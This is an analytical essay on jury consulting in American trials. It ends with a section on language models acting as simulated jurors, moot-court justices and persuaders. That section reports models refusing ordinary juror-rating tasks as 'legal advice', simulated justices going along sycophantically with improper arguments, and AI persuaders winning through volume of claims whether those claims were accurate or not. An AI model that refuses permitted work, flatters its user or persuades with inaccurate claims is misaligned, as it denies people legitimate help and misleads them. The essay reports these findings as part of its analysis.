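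Under this decision, the carpenter's lawyer could ask the manufacturer's engineer whether he had met a jury consultant and whether he had rehearsed. A jury might trust him less if he said yes. The lawyer could not normally ask what the consultant had told him to change. But the engineer would still have to answer questions about the saw, including how much a better guard would have cost, because the work-product doctrine does not protect the underlying facts.

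*Cendant* was about preparing a witness, so it did not settle how courts should treat a shadow jury's reports. The rule's wording fits those reports well, since a party's consultant prepares them for the trial. The consultant's recommendations would probably count as opinion work product. The shadow jurors' raw answers might be only ordinary work product, but the carpenter would still struggle to show hardship, because he could have sent his own shadow jury to the same public trial. A judge might not be persuaded by the reply that he couldn't afford one.

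A lawyer's files on the real jurors are probably also work product, which makes Alsup's ban on personal appeals hard to enforce. If the manufacturer's lawyer quoted a juror's favorite novel in closing, the carpenter's lawyer could not easily show that his opponent had found it on her profile. Alsup would have required search records to show when each side had learned of a juror's misconduct. A judge could also inspect those records in private to see whether the novel appeared in them.

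## Why American law permits jury consulting, and the case against it

American law permits jury consulting mostly by not forbidding it. Few courts or legislatures have considered whether litigants should be able to hire jury consultants at all. Courts have decided narrower questions, such as whether opponents can find out what a consultant told a witness (*Cendant*) and whether a litigant may have jurors followed (*Sinclair*).

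Courts rule only on disputes that someone brings to them, and few people have a reason to challenge jury consulting. Green, who defended the consultants in Wisconsin Law Journal's *Trial consultants role challenged* (2005), said that when both sides use them, "nobody is interested in raising the issues". The article also mentions a wealthy lawyer who was fighting the use of consultants, but Green did not expect such challenges to spread.

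A losing party would struggle to appeal on this ground. Appeal courts correct judges' errors, and the judge in the saw case made no ruling when the manufacturer hired its consultant. The carpenter also couldn't show that the consultant changed the verdict, because the jury gives no reasons and the consultant's files are probably protected as work product.

Judges come closest to addressing whether jury consulting is proper when a defendant asks for public money to hire a consultant, but they consider only whether the service is necessary. Any explanation of why the law tolerates the practice therefore has to draw on decisions about other subjects, the writing of scholars and consultants, and what the rules of trial procedure imply.

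| Reason for permitting jury consulting | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Consultants do more systematically what lawyers always did | Scholars and consultants, with some support from *Cendant* |
| Each side can answer the other | Courts' general view of trials, which consultants apply to their own work |
| Parties have rights to a lawyer and to an unbiased jury | Courts, though scholars extend these rights to consultants |
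| The judge and the rules of evidence limit what jurors hear | Mostly inferred from trial procedure |
| The measured effects are modest | Scholars |
| A ban would require opening lawyers' private preparation | Inferred from the work-product rule |

### Old habits, done more systematically

Lawyers were publishing jury selection guides for each other more than a century ago, according to Katz's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Trial Consultants on Perceptions of Procedural Justice and Juror Verdicts*. They have also always tried out arguments on colleagues and relatives. It is hard to say why the law should let the manufacturer's lawyer describe the saw case to his brother-in-law but not to 24 strangers in a hotel.

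This argument is flawed because doing something on a large scale can change how it affects people. Anyone may recognize a juror in the street, but Harry Sinclair went to jail for having detectives watch jurors all day. A long history is also a weak defense of a bad practice, since striking jurors by race was a long-standing practice too.

Defenders can reply that a mock jury, unlike Sinclair's detectives, puts no pressure on real jurors. For strikes, they can argue that systematic research may be a better guide than lawyers' usual assumptions. Katz describes research by Wiener and Stolle on a death-penalty case in which lawyers expected race, marital status, political ideology and several other traits to predict jurors' votes. None of them did, but being a parent, which the lawyers had missed, was related to the verdict. A lawyer with a survey would at least have had less reason to rely on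 race.

### Two sides that can answer each other

American courts expect partisan lawyers to expose the weaknesses in each other's cases. Consultants say their work is part of this. Jason Barnes and Brian Patterson, who design courtroom graphics, cite a published chart of gun deaths in Florida. Its vertical axis was upside down, so deaths seemed to fall after the state passed its Stand Your Ground law, although they had actually risen. Barnes and Patterson say that if a lawyer showed jurors such a chart, the other side's consultant would spot the problem and help that side's lawyer object or cross-examine the witness about it.

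Barnes and Patterson were replying to Benforado, a law professor who argued in *Do Trial Consultants Spell the End of Justice?* that the adversary system makes the problem worse. In his view, it encourages each side to concentrate on winning and lets lawyers easily excuse aggressive tactics by saying they are only countering what the other side is doing.

The consultants' argument holds for their work on evidence and presentation, since the opponent can correct a chart that everyone in the courtroom sees. But the carpenter's lawyers can't correct the manufacturer's strike list, because they never see it, and they can't tell that a phrase in the opening statement was the best of six that the manufacturer tested. They can only do the same kind of research themselves, so for hidden research the argument depends on both sides being able to pay.

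### The right to a lawyer and an unbiased jury

The Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to a lawyer and to an impartial jury. One argument for jury consulting is that if a defendant may have a lawyer to look for biased jurors, the lawyer may get help from someone who knows how to find them. The early history of the trade fits this argument well. Diane Wiley, who worked on the Wounded Knee and Joan Little trials and helped found the National Jury Project, says people volunteered because they knew many jurors would be biased against the defendants from the start.

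However, clients hire jury consultants to get a favorable jury, when their right is only to an impartial one. Benforado objects that courts question prospective jurors to "screen out bias, not screen for it". For example, a consultant for a manufacturer in an injury suit has no reason to point out a prospective juror who thinks all injury lawyers are crooks, because that bias helps the manufacturer.

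Wiley replied that nobody can stack a jury with two or three strikes, and that after hundreds of trials she is usually content if most of the people biased against her side are gone. She also argued that it would be unethical for a consultant not to help the client win. This fairly describes a partisan system, but it doesn't answer Benforado's objection when only one side is good at choosing its strikes. The constitutional argument is also weaker in the saw case, because the carpenter has no right to a lawyer at public expense and the manufacturer has only money at stake.

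### What the judge can stop

The manufacturer's lawyers can show jurors only the evidence the judge admits, no matter how much research the company has done. The judge can also cut off a question in voir dire, stop an improper closing argument, and in many civil cases reduce an award that is far too high. Barnes and Patterson say the judiciary already protects the integrity of trials.

FindLaw's *Review of Neil and Dorit Kressel's Stack and Sway* draws a similar lesson from the 1997 murder trial of Louise Woodward, a British nanny in Massachusetts. Prosecutors won a second-degree murder conviction without a consultant, but Judge Hiller Zobel set it aside. The reviewer concluded that judges can do a lot to limit what consultants achieve, though lawyers can't easily predict when a judge will do so.

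These powers mostly concern what lawyers say, and a consultant can change the outcome without anyone saying anything improper. The mock jurors who heard a request for $5 million awarded about four times as much as those who didn't, and in many states no judge would have stopped the lawyer from making it. Judges also can't disallow a strike just because it was well chosen. They could limit these effects through general rules, such as a ban on naming a figure, but someone would first have to study the effects, and consultants have most of the data and no duty to share it.

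### "It barely works"

Many scholars doubt that consultants make much difference. Katz describes a study of jurors in sexual assault trials in which the evidence explained 34 percent of the variation in the verdicts jurors favored, and jurors' characteristics and attitudes explained 2 percent. If consultants can affect verdicts only through those characteristics and attitudes, there seems to be little to regulate.

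The research behind this defense is mostly about jury selection. Katz points out that researchers have almost ignored the rest of a consultant's job, including mock trials and witness preparation. She describes how MCI prepared for its 1980 trial against AT&T. One mock jury heard MCI's lawyers put the lost profits at $100 million and awarded that amount. Another heard no figure and awarded $900 million. Two mock juries can't prove much, but the result would have been valuable to a client planning to ask for $100 million, and it had nothing to do with jury selection.

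Lawyers who have used consultants credit them with higher verdicts and more leverage in settlement talks, according to *Jury consulting booms in the Carolinas* (Cox, 2026). They may be wrong, since they rarely know how their cases would have gone without the consultants. But consultants can't consistently tell critics that their work has no effect if they tell clients that it wins cases.

Most importantly, the defense that jury consulting is ineffective gets weaker as the tools improve, and it gives no reason to permit a version that works. A machine-learning model trained on 273 mock jurors has already predicted verdicts about 12 points more accurately than three professionals. Benforado thinks consultants are effective, expects them to become far more so, and objects to the partisan use of their skills for that reason.

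Better tools would also weaken some of the other defenses. A highly accurate forecast would be harder to describe as the kind of hunch lawyers have always had, and the other side would need equally good research to answer it. Greater accuracy would not affect the defense that lawyers' files are private. Courts that rely on consultants being ineffective should at least check periodically whether they still are, for example by having struck jurors watch a sample of trials and vote, as Zeisel and Diamond did in Illinois.

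### What it would take to enforce a ban

A state ban on hiring jury consultants would be easy to evade and hard to enforce. A manufacturer could put a psychologist on its permanent staff, or its law firm could employ a lawyer with a doctorate in statistics. A judge would then have to decide which conversations were legal advice and which were jury consulting. That would require reading notes in which the lawyers discuss the weak points of their case, which are the notes the work-product rule protects most strongly.

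A narrower ban could avoid much of this. For instance, a court could forbid shadow juries and punish anyone it caught paying people to sit in the public seats as part of one. It wouldn't have to read a lawyer's notes on strategy to do so. In *Oracle v. Google*, Judge Alsup got both sides to give up internet searches on jurors. The privacy argument is therefore a strong objection to banning advice but a weaker one to banning particular activities.

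Even the narrow bans would depend heavily on lawyers' honesty, because searches leave no trace in the courtroom and a mock trial can take place in another state. A ban on peremptory strikes is easier to enforce because strikes happen in front of the judge.

### Unequal money

In *Profiling the Profilers*, Strier and Shestowsky (1999) examined how jury consulting affects justice at trial and what, if anything, should be done about it. The most common complaint is that only one side can afford the service. Defenders usually answer that money already buys better lawyers, investigators and expert witnesses. Lieberman and Sales, whose book Katz quotes, say the imbalance between rich and poor litigants would exist even without consultants.

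That is true, but adding to the imbalance may still do harm. In jury selection, inequality between the sides may do more damage than consulting itself, because their strikes tend to cancel out only when both sides choose them equally well.

Courts have accepted that some expert help is too important to depend on whether a defendant can pay for it. Glen Burton Ake faced the death penalty in Oklahoma for murdering a couple, and his only defense was insanity. He could not afford a psychiatrist, and the trial judge refused to provide one. The state's psychiatrists had never examined whether he was sane at the time of the killings, so the jury heard no expert evidence on that question. Those psychiatrists did testify that he was dangerous, and the jury sentenced him to death.

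In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that if a defendant shows that sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial, the state must provide access to a psychiatrist. The justices said that a state need not buy a poor defendant everything a richer one might have, but must supply the "basic tools" of a defense. They weighed three things:

1. What the defendant stands to lose.
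2. What providing the help would cost the state. The justices added that a state, unlike a private litigant, has no legitimate interest in keeping an advantage that casts doubt on the verdict.
3. How much the help is likely to be worth, and how likely a mistake is without it.

A defendant facing execution who wants a jury consultant does well on the first two factors but has a harder time with the third. Ake could hardly prove insanity without a psychiatrist, but any lawyer can question jurors and use strikes without a consultant. The defendant would do best to point to a specific task that a lawyer can't do alone, such as a survey showing that news coverage has turned the county against him.

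This creates a problem for anyone who defends jury consulting on the ground that it has little effect. If consultants barely help, judges can refuse to pay for them, and rich clients are wasting their money. But if they help a good deal, poor defendants have a strong claim to them under *Ake*. Poor defendants can also point to what rich defendants spend on consultants as evidence that they help.

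In federal criminal cases, a statute lets judges pay for services "necessary for adequate representation". U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* explains that this can include services for defendants who have hired their own lawyer. Judges have applied such standards to jury consultants in different ways.

- In a 2003 murder case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States v. Rivera* records that the judge refused the defendants' joint request for a consultant.
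- The Federal Judicial Center's *Sealed Order Granting Motion for Funds to Hire Jury Consulting Service*, a form for death-penalty cases, authorizes $3,500.
- Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, asked for $40,000 for help in choosing the military equivalent of a jury. The ABA's *Motion to Compel Appointment of Expert Assistance in Member Selection* (2018) reprints the request along with the judge's order granting the appointment.
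- A Los Angeles judge appointed a consultant at $175 an hour to help the defense in the trial over the beating of Reginald Denny during the 1992 riots, according to Katz.

A sum of $3,500 would cover half the cost of a small online study. At $60 a person, it would pay for 58 mock jurors and leave almost nothing for analyzing their answers. It may be better spent on several hours of advice on a questionnaire, since specific questions about attitudes reveal much more than general ones about fairness.

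None of this helps the carpenter, because *Ake* concerns criminal defendants. But injury lawyers often work for a share of the award and pay the costs in the meantime, so his access to a consultant depends less on his savings than on the size of his claim. A firm can easily justify a $7,000 study if it expects $2 million, but not if it expects $60,000.

Benforado doubts that public funding would fix the problem. He expects rich defendants to keep hiring the best consultants, and prosecutors to demand their own once the defense has them. Both sides would then pay to manipulate the jury, which he calls "a profound waste of societal resources".

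He has a point about strikes. If the carpenter and the manufacturer each spend $40,000 on choosing strikes and do it equally well, they have spent $80,000 and their odds are roughly the same as before, but neither dares to stop first. Mock juries are less wasteful. If none of the mock jurors understand the engineer's evidence, he can explain it better at trial, which helps the real jurors. Public money would do the most good where the other side already has a consultant, or where a survey could support moving the trial.

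### Do people think it is unfair?

Even a consultant who changes no verdicts could do harm by making the public think that money buys juries. In *Perceived Fairness of the Psychologist Trial Consultant*, Stolle, Robbennolt and Wiener (1996) tested how consultants affect people's sense of fairness by giving 132 undergraduates in St. Louis written summaries of a homicide case and a civil suit over a death. The summaries varied in who won and whether each side had a consultant to help with jury selection and presentation. The students rated the trial's fairness on 21 questions.

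Taking all the ratings together, the researchers found that having a consultant on either side made no reliable difference. The evidence in both summaries favored the prosecution or the plaintiff, and the outcome mattered more to students, who thought the procedure fairer when that side won.

When Stolle and colleagues analyzed the ratings one at a time, they found a few differences. For example, students thought the legal authorities had behaved more ethically when the defendant had no consultant. But testing 21 ratings separately at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about one false positive for each comparison, even if consultants make no difference. The researchers treated these results only as a guide for later studies.

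Katz ran a larger experiment with 255 people from a New York college. They read a criminal case in which the evidence favored the prosecution, favored the defense or was ambiguous, and one side or both had a consultant. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who had a jury consultant | Overall fairness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4.96 | 4.99 |
| Defense only | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Prosecution only | 4.57 | 4.65 |

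People thought the trial less fair when only the prosecution had a consultant than when both sides did, but they did not seem to mind when only the defense had one. Who had a consultant explained only about 3 percent of the variation in fairness ratings. The differences in neutrality were not quite statistically significant.

Consultants had no detectable effect on the verdicts, which followed the evidence. The share of guilty verdicts was 9 percent when the evidence favored the defense, 22 percent when it was ambiguous and 64 percent when it favored the prosecution.

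Between a quarter and a third of Katz's participants could not correctly say who had used a consultant, so the effect on people who notice may be larger than she measured. Her experiment also had no group in which neither side used a consultant, so it can show that people dislike a one-sided advantage for the state, but not whether they would prefer a trial without consultants.

Griffith and colleagues surveyed 1,251 people in airports and outside shopping centers for a 2007 study that Katz summarizes. Eighteen percent said that if they were jurors and learned that one side had a consultant, they would be biased against that side. Almost nobody said they would favor it. If those answers are accurate, about nine juries in ten would include at least one person biased against the side with the consultant. But people are poor at predicting their own biases, so the true figure could be higher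 or lower.

Griffith and colleagues advised consultants to keep a low profile in court, or stay away if possible. That is sensible advice for a client, but it weakens the argument that the public accepts jury consulting, because jurors can't object to something they don't know about. Witness preparation seems to worry people less. In a 2005 poll by members of the consultants' own society, 73 percent of more than 500 people thought it was a good idea.

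### What a jury is for

Some critics would object to jury consulting even if both sides had equally good consultants and nobody minded. In *We, the Jury* (1994), the political theorist Jeffrey Abramson contrasts two ideas of the jury. In one, jurors represent the groups they come from and vote accordingly. In the other, which Abramson prefers, people with different experiences reason together until they reach a verdict they can all accept.

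Scientific jury selection fits the first idea much better. Before any witness testifies, the manufacturer's consultant estimates that No. 7 has a 73 percent chance of voting for the carpenter, so the lawyers strike her. In Abramson's view, this treats a citizen as a vote to be counted in advance, when the lawyers should have to convince her.

A consultant could answer that jurors' opinions affect their votes whether or not anyone measures them. The Chicago researchers' finding that the first majority nearly always wins also suggests that discussion seldom changes the result as much as Abramson would hope. But an ideal can be worth protecting even if people often fall short of it. Abramson's argument is strongest against strikes, because they remove people from the discussion. It is weaker against mock juries, which lawyers often use to learn how to convince people who disagree with them.

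### Comparing the proposed reforms

Critics of jury consulting have proposed some remedies that would reduce the richer side's advantage and others that would only make consultants more competent.

| Reform | Would it help the side with less money? | Could courts enforce it without reading lawyers' files? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban jury consultants | Partly, though rich clients could use their own staff | No |
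| Make parties disclose that they have one | Only if a judge acts on it | Mostly |
| License consultants | No, and it might raise prices | Yes |
| Pay for consultants for poor defendants | Yes | Yes |
| Have a neutral court unit choose juries | Yes | Yes |
| Give lawyers less information about jurors | Somewhat | Partly |
| Improve contracts with consultants | No | Yes, if the client complains |

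A disclosure rule could require each side to tell the judge and its opponent that it has hired a consultant, and for what purpose. Under *Cendant*, a lawyer may already ask a witness whether a consultant helped him rehearse, so the consultant's involvement is not always secret. Disclosure would be most useful in criminal cases, because a judge who knew that the prosecution had a consultant would have a good reason to fund one for the defense. Telling the jurors is a worse idea, since some would hold the hiring against the client.

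Jury consultants need no license, so a consultant expelled from the American Society of Trial Consultants can keep working. The society's members first formally debated accreditation in 2004. Katz quotes a former president of the society's foundation, who complained that admitting anyone makes it hard to improve the profession's image. She also quotes a writer named Moran, who takes the opposing view that jury consulting has no established body of knowledge that a person must master to do it well.

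Moran's objection is a good one. No training reliably separates consultants who predict well from those who don't, so it's unclear what an examination would test. A license might mostly keep out cheaper competitors, which would make the inequality worse. But a state could license consultants for their conduct without certifying their skill. It could let anyone practice who agreed to a few rules, such as leaving real jurors alone and keeping mock jurors away from the trial, and bar anyone who broke them. That would fill a gap, but a small one, because lawyers are already responsible for most of what their consultants do.

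Benforado opposes a ban because it would throw away useful psychological knowledge. He instead wants to end partisan consulting and move the experts into a "trial integrity unit" within the courts. The unit would choose juries without lawyers' involvement or peremptory strikes. It would also review evidence for known problems, such as police influence on eyewitness identifications, and look for patterns in judges' decisions.

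Wiley objected that no unit could know a case as well as the lawyers do, so it would miss biases that mattered. She would also keep strikes to protect against biased jurors whom the judge refuses to excuse. Barnes and Patterson would rather train judges. As a cheaper experiment, the court could hire one consultant to write a juror questionnaire and give both sides the answers. The lawyers could still suggest questions and challenge jurors. The carpenter would start with the same information as the manufacturer, though the manufacturer could still analyze it better.

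**Limiting information about jurors.** Courts could also shorten questionnaires, restrict searches or withhold jurors' names. This would protect privacy and give consultants less to work with, but it would make biased jurors harder to find. As critics of Maryland's narrow questioning argued, it may also push lawyers toward the race-based strikes that *Batson* forbids. Courts should therefore restrict searches into jurors' private lives before they restrict questions about the case.

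**Better contracts.** Heise and Heise treat the problem as one of research quality and would rely on contracts between consultants and clients to address it. They think consultants' private studies raise fewer concerns about research integrity than other empirical work in the social sciences, but still need some scrutiny because they are meant to influence trials. They single out mock jury studies and related surveys.

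A useful contract for the saw case might require the consultant to write down the study plan before collecting data, report every version tested, explain whom the study excluded and hand over the raw answers. The manufacturer could then hire somebody else to check the results. This would work only if the manufacturer's lawyers knew what to ask for, which is why Heise and Heise propose training in law school.

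Contracts are a sensible remedy for bad research and need no new law, but they protect only the people who sign them. The manufacturer has good reason to demand an accurate model, but none to ask whether the model is fair to the carpenter, who can't afford one, or to the jurors the manufacturer uses it to strike. If the clause works as intended, the manufacturer gets better at choosing whom to strike, and its advantage over the carpenter grows.

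## Language models as simulated jurors and as persuaders

Lawyers who test arguments on human mock jurors can afford only a few versions because they pay every participant, but with language models they can test hundreds. One model writes the versions, another responds as a juror would, and a program keeps the version that scores best. Companies already sell simulated jurors for this purpose, but nobody has shown that simulated jurors prefer the same arguments as real ones. The evidence that models can persuade people is much stronger. In text conversations, they have persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, apparently by supplying more information rather than by tailoring it to the person.

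### Writing many versions and keeping the best

In the saw case, the manufacturer's lawyers could run this loop overnight.

1. One model reads the case file and writes fifty opening statements. Some stress the carpenter's experience, and others stress that the saw met government standards.
2. A second model plays the audience. For each of forty juror profiles, it reads every statement and estimates how likely that person would be to side with the manufacturer.
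3. A program averages the scores and keeps the five best statements.
4. The first model rewrites those five, and the scoring starts again.

Testing the first fifty statements on people, with a hundred mock jurors for each at $60 a head, would cost $300,000.

The second model stands in for the evaluator, the person or system whose judgment the lawyers want to win. The loop works only as well as the stand-in's scores match the evaluator's judgments. Suppose the statements' effects on real jurors have a standard deviation of *σ*, and the stand-in's scores have a correlation of *r* with those effects. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring statement can be expected to beat an average one by *r* × *σ* × *m*, where *m* is the expected highest value among as many random draws from a standard bell curve as there are statements. For 12 statements *m* is 1.63, and for 100 it is 2.51. If *σ* is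 3 percentage points, the gains are as follows.

| Statements written | Useless stand-in (*r* = 0) | Weak stand-in (*r* = 0.3) | Good stand-in (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 0 | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |

In this example, doubling the stand-in's accuracy helps more than writing eight times as many statements. If the stand-in tends to give higher scores to statements that real jurors dislike, *r* is negative, and writing more statements leads to a worse choice.

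In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a loop of this kind on real people. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations about British political issues to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

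People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. Selecting replies in this way added 2.3 points to the change in opinion among openly available models. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. For models that AI companies had already trained extensively, the gain was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar (a small *σ* in the formula) to leave much to choose from.

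The model that stood in for people was trained on tens of thousands of real reactions, and a lawyer who simply asks a chatbot to answer like a juror has no comparable model.

### How closely simulated jurors match people

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) began by asking several models to invent jury panels. Some refused to rate evidence as a juror would, on the ground that this would be legal advice. The others produced jurors including a 102-year-old who worked part-time as a marine biologist and a DJ, and Michael Scott, a paper-company manager from Scranton, Pennsylvania, who is the main character of the television comedy *The Office*.

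The researchers then recruited hundreds of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how incriminating several confessions were. They gave three models each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked the models to predict that person's rating.

| Prediction | Average error, in points | Compared with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| The human group's average rating | 2.03 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | 24% larger |
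| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | 44% larger |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | 66% larger |

The 2.03 in the first row is how far people's ratings typically lay from their group's average, so it is also the error from predicting that average for everyone and ignoring the profiles. All three models had larger errors, although a client would need some human ratings to know the average.

Much of the error was systematic, with Claude's ratings averaging 2.34 points too low and Gemini's 0.81 too high. As with human mock jurors, a constant error would matter little when comparing two arguments, but these errors varied. Claude and Gemini in particular were less accurate for jurors who were Black, Hispanic, poor or less educated, so their advice would probably be worst in districts where many such people serve.

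Harrington and Stillwell also trained an open-source model on the human ratings, which made it considerably more accurate. That fits the success of a stand-in trained on real conversations, and it suggests that simulated jurors can extend research on human mock juries but not yet replace it. The researchers complain that commercial products lack such checks. One company, JuryLab, uses a proprietary system to analyze the facial expressions of people watching trial videos, but nobody has tested the system against representative data on jurors.

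The experiment did not measure whether a model can tell which of two arguments people would find more convincing, the ability the loop depends on most. AI companies have also since replaced all three models with more capable ones.

### Twenty newer models, twenty different juries

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them newer, on whether addressing the jury helps a defendant.

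Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 criminal cases in which the defendant had a plausible excuse, such as self-defense. A practicing lawyer reviewed the cases. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it. Each defendant gave a statement of about 15 sentences appealing for sympathy, justifying the act or expressing remorse. Every model played 12 jurors, ranging from very conservative to very liberal, and chose a verdict with and without the statement. Wu scored the verdicts for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15 and collected 432,000 decisions in all.

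| Model | Average reduction in severity | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.31 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

In every model, at least two-thirds of the verdicts stayed the same. On average, the statement helped the defendant in five models and hurt in the other 15. A defense lawyer who consulted Gemini 3 Flash would be inclined to let the client speak, while one who consulted Claude Opus 4.6 would advise silence. Even two of Google's models differ noticeably from each other.

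The results don't show which model is right, because no human jurors judged these cases. Wu points out that the simulated juries resemble real ones in several ways. For example, psychologists have found that emotional pleas can backfire and that jurors tend to be more lenient toward people like themselves, and both patterns appear in the simulations. But the models' training text probably includes this research, so they could reproduce its best-known findings and still fail to predict how people in one county will react to a new argument about a table saw.

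The effect of shared background is also a reason to distrust simulated jurors. Real jurors' backgrounds predict their verdicts poorly, so a simulated juror whose vote depends heavily on the profile in its prompt may exaggerate how much background influences the people it represents.

A jury consultant could check this cheaply for a particular case by having a few hundred human mock jurors judge four versions of the closing argument and seeing whether the simulated jurors ranked them in the same order. The arguments would have to be new, since a model's training data might include a published experiment such as the one on the $5 million request. If the rankings agreed, the lawyers would have some reason to trust the simulation to rank another fifty similar versions.

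### Simulated judges

Appeals lawyers rehearse in moot courts, which are practice hearings where other people play the judges. Rich clients can hire former judges for these hearings. Lawyers with less money improvise, and one used to argue in front of a mirror while turning over index cards with questions on them. Peter Henderson's research group at Princeton University wants to give such lawyers a better way to practice. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play individual U.S. Supreme Court justices in 62 cases from 2024.

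The models received the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and had to generate a given justice's next question. Some could also search the case documents and look up the justices' voting records. People often found the generated questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. But the models' questions were less varied than the justices'.

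The researchers also tested how the models responded when a lawyer was rude to the court or suddenly argued for the other side. A real justice would object, but the models often went along with it. Zhang and colleagues call this sycophancy and warn that simpler tests would have missed it. For a lawyer preparing a case, an agreeable simulated justice is worse than a hostile one, because the lawyer may go to court with an argument that nobody has challenged.

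*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared a model's decisions with those of real judges. In an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 U.S. federal judges had each decided a version of the same war-crimes appeal. The convicted man either showed remorse and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. His remorse had no bearing on the legal question, which was whether a conviction required him to have directed his help specifically toward the crimes. The judges also received a precedent that favored either upholding or reversing the conviction.

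The largest difference came where precedent supported conviction. All the judges who saw the unrepentant defendant upheld the conviction, but only about 40 percent of those who saw the remorseful one did. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times in each condition, and it upheld the conviction 24 times for the unrepentant defendant and all 25 times for the remorseful one. Over the whole experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy did not reliably affect its decisions. Law students had behaved similarly.

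The exact percentages mean little because only 31 judges were split among four conditions. Some of the judges' responses to precedent were also odd. But the difference in how the judges and the model treated sympathy is still large enough to take seriously.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy, and they asked it to adopt the philosophy of legal realism, which holds that judges weigh more than the formal law. Neither instruction produced a sympathy effect. Asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it estimated 18 in three conditions and 17 in the fourth. One prompt, which cast it as a legal scholar reviewing the trial court, did produce a sympathy effect. The researchers say this brought it closer to the judges, but by their own description the model now favored convicting the sympathetic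 man, the reverse of what the judges did.

Posner and Saran also ran four newer models that could read the complete documents, each at two randomness settings. In three of the eight runs the model was milder toward the sympathetic defendant, in one it was harsher, and in four there was no reliable difference. The researchers think GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. This doesn't fit their description of the method, in which the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

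A more convincing explanation is that models learn from what judges write. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in explaining a decision, so a model trained on judicial opinions would have little chance to learn that sympathy affects decisions. Jurors usually give no reasons, so a model would have even fewer explanations of their decisions to learn from.

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, since that would imply that students judge better than professionals. Even if judges ought to ignore sympathy, a model that ignores it is a bad guide to how a real judge will react, and might lead a lawyer to cut the details that would have won the appeal.

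This problem largely disappears if the evaluator is itself a model. A lawyer appearing before an AI arbitrator could test arguments on another copy of the same system, if the lawyer could get one, and *r* in the formula would be close to 1.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg's 2025 experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The best of eight prompts, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Prompts based on moral appeals or on deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length and exchange personal stories, did worse than the plain instruction.

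The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across prompts, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people, in 18,978 conversations. Each participant chatted by text with a model or a human persuader about a British policy question for around 14 minutes. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

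| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

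The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

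This is good evidence that the AI won by writing more and faster. The evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people is weaker, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. Truth seems to have mattered little, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

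In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A trial lawyer needs jurors to stay persuaded only until they reach a verdict, so the immediate effects matter more in court.

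But a courtroom removes most of the AI's advantage. A lawyer speaks at human speed, often under a time limit, and jurors can't write back. The other side also gets to reply, whereas no rival persuader answered the AI's claims in these experiments. A model that helped write the closing argument would therefore be much like the slowed-down AI, which could only match a good debater.

### How much does personal information add?

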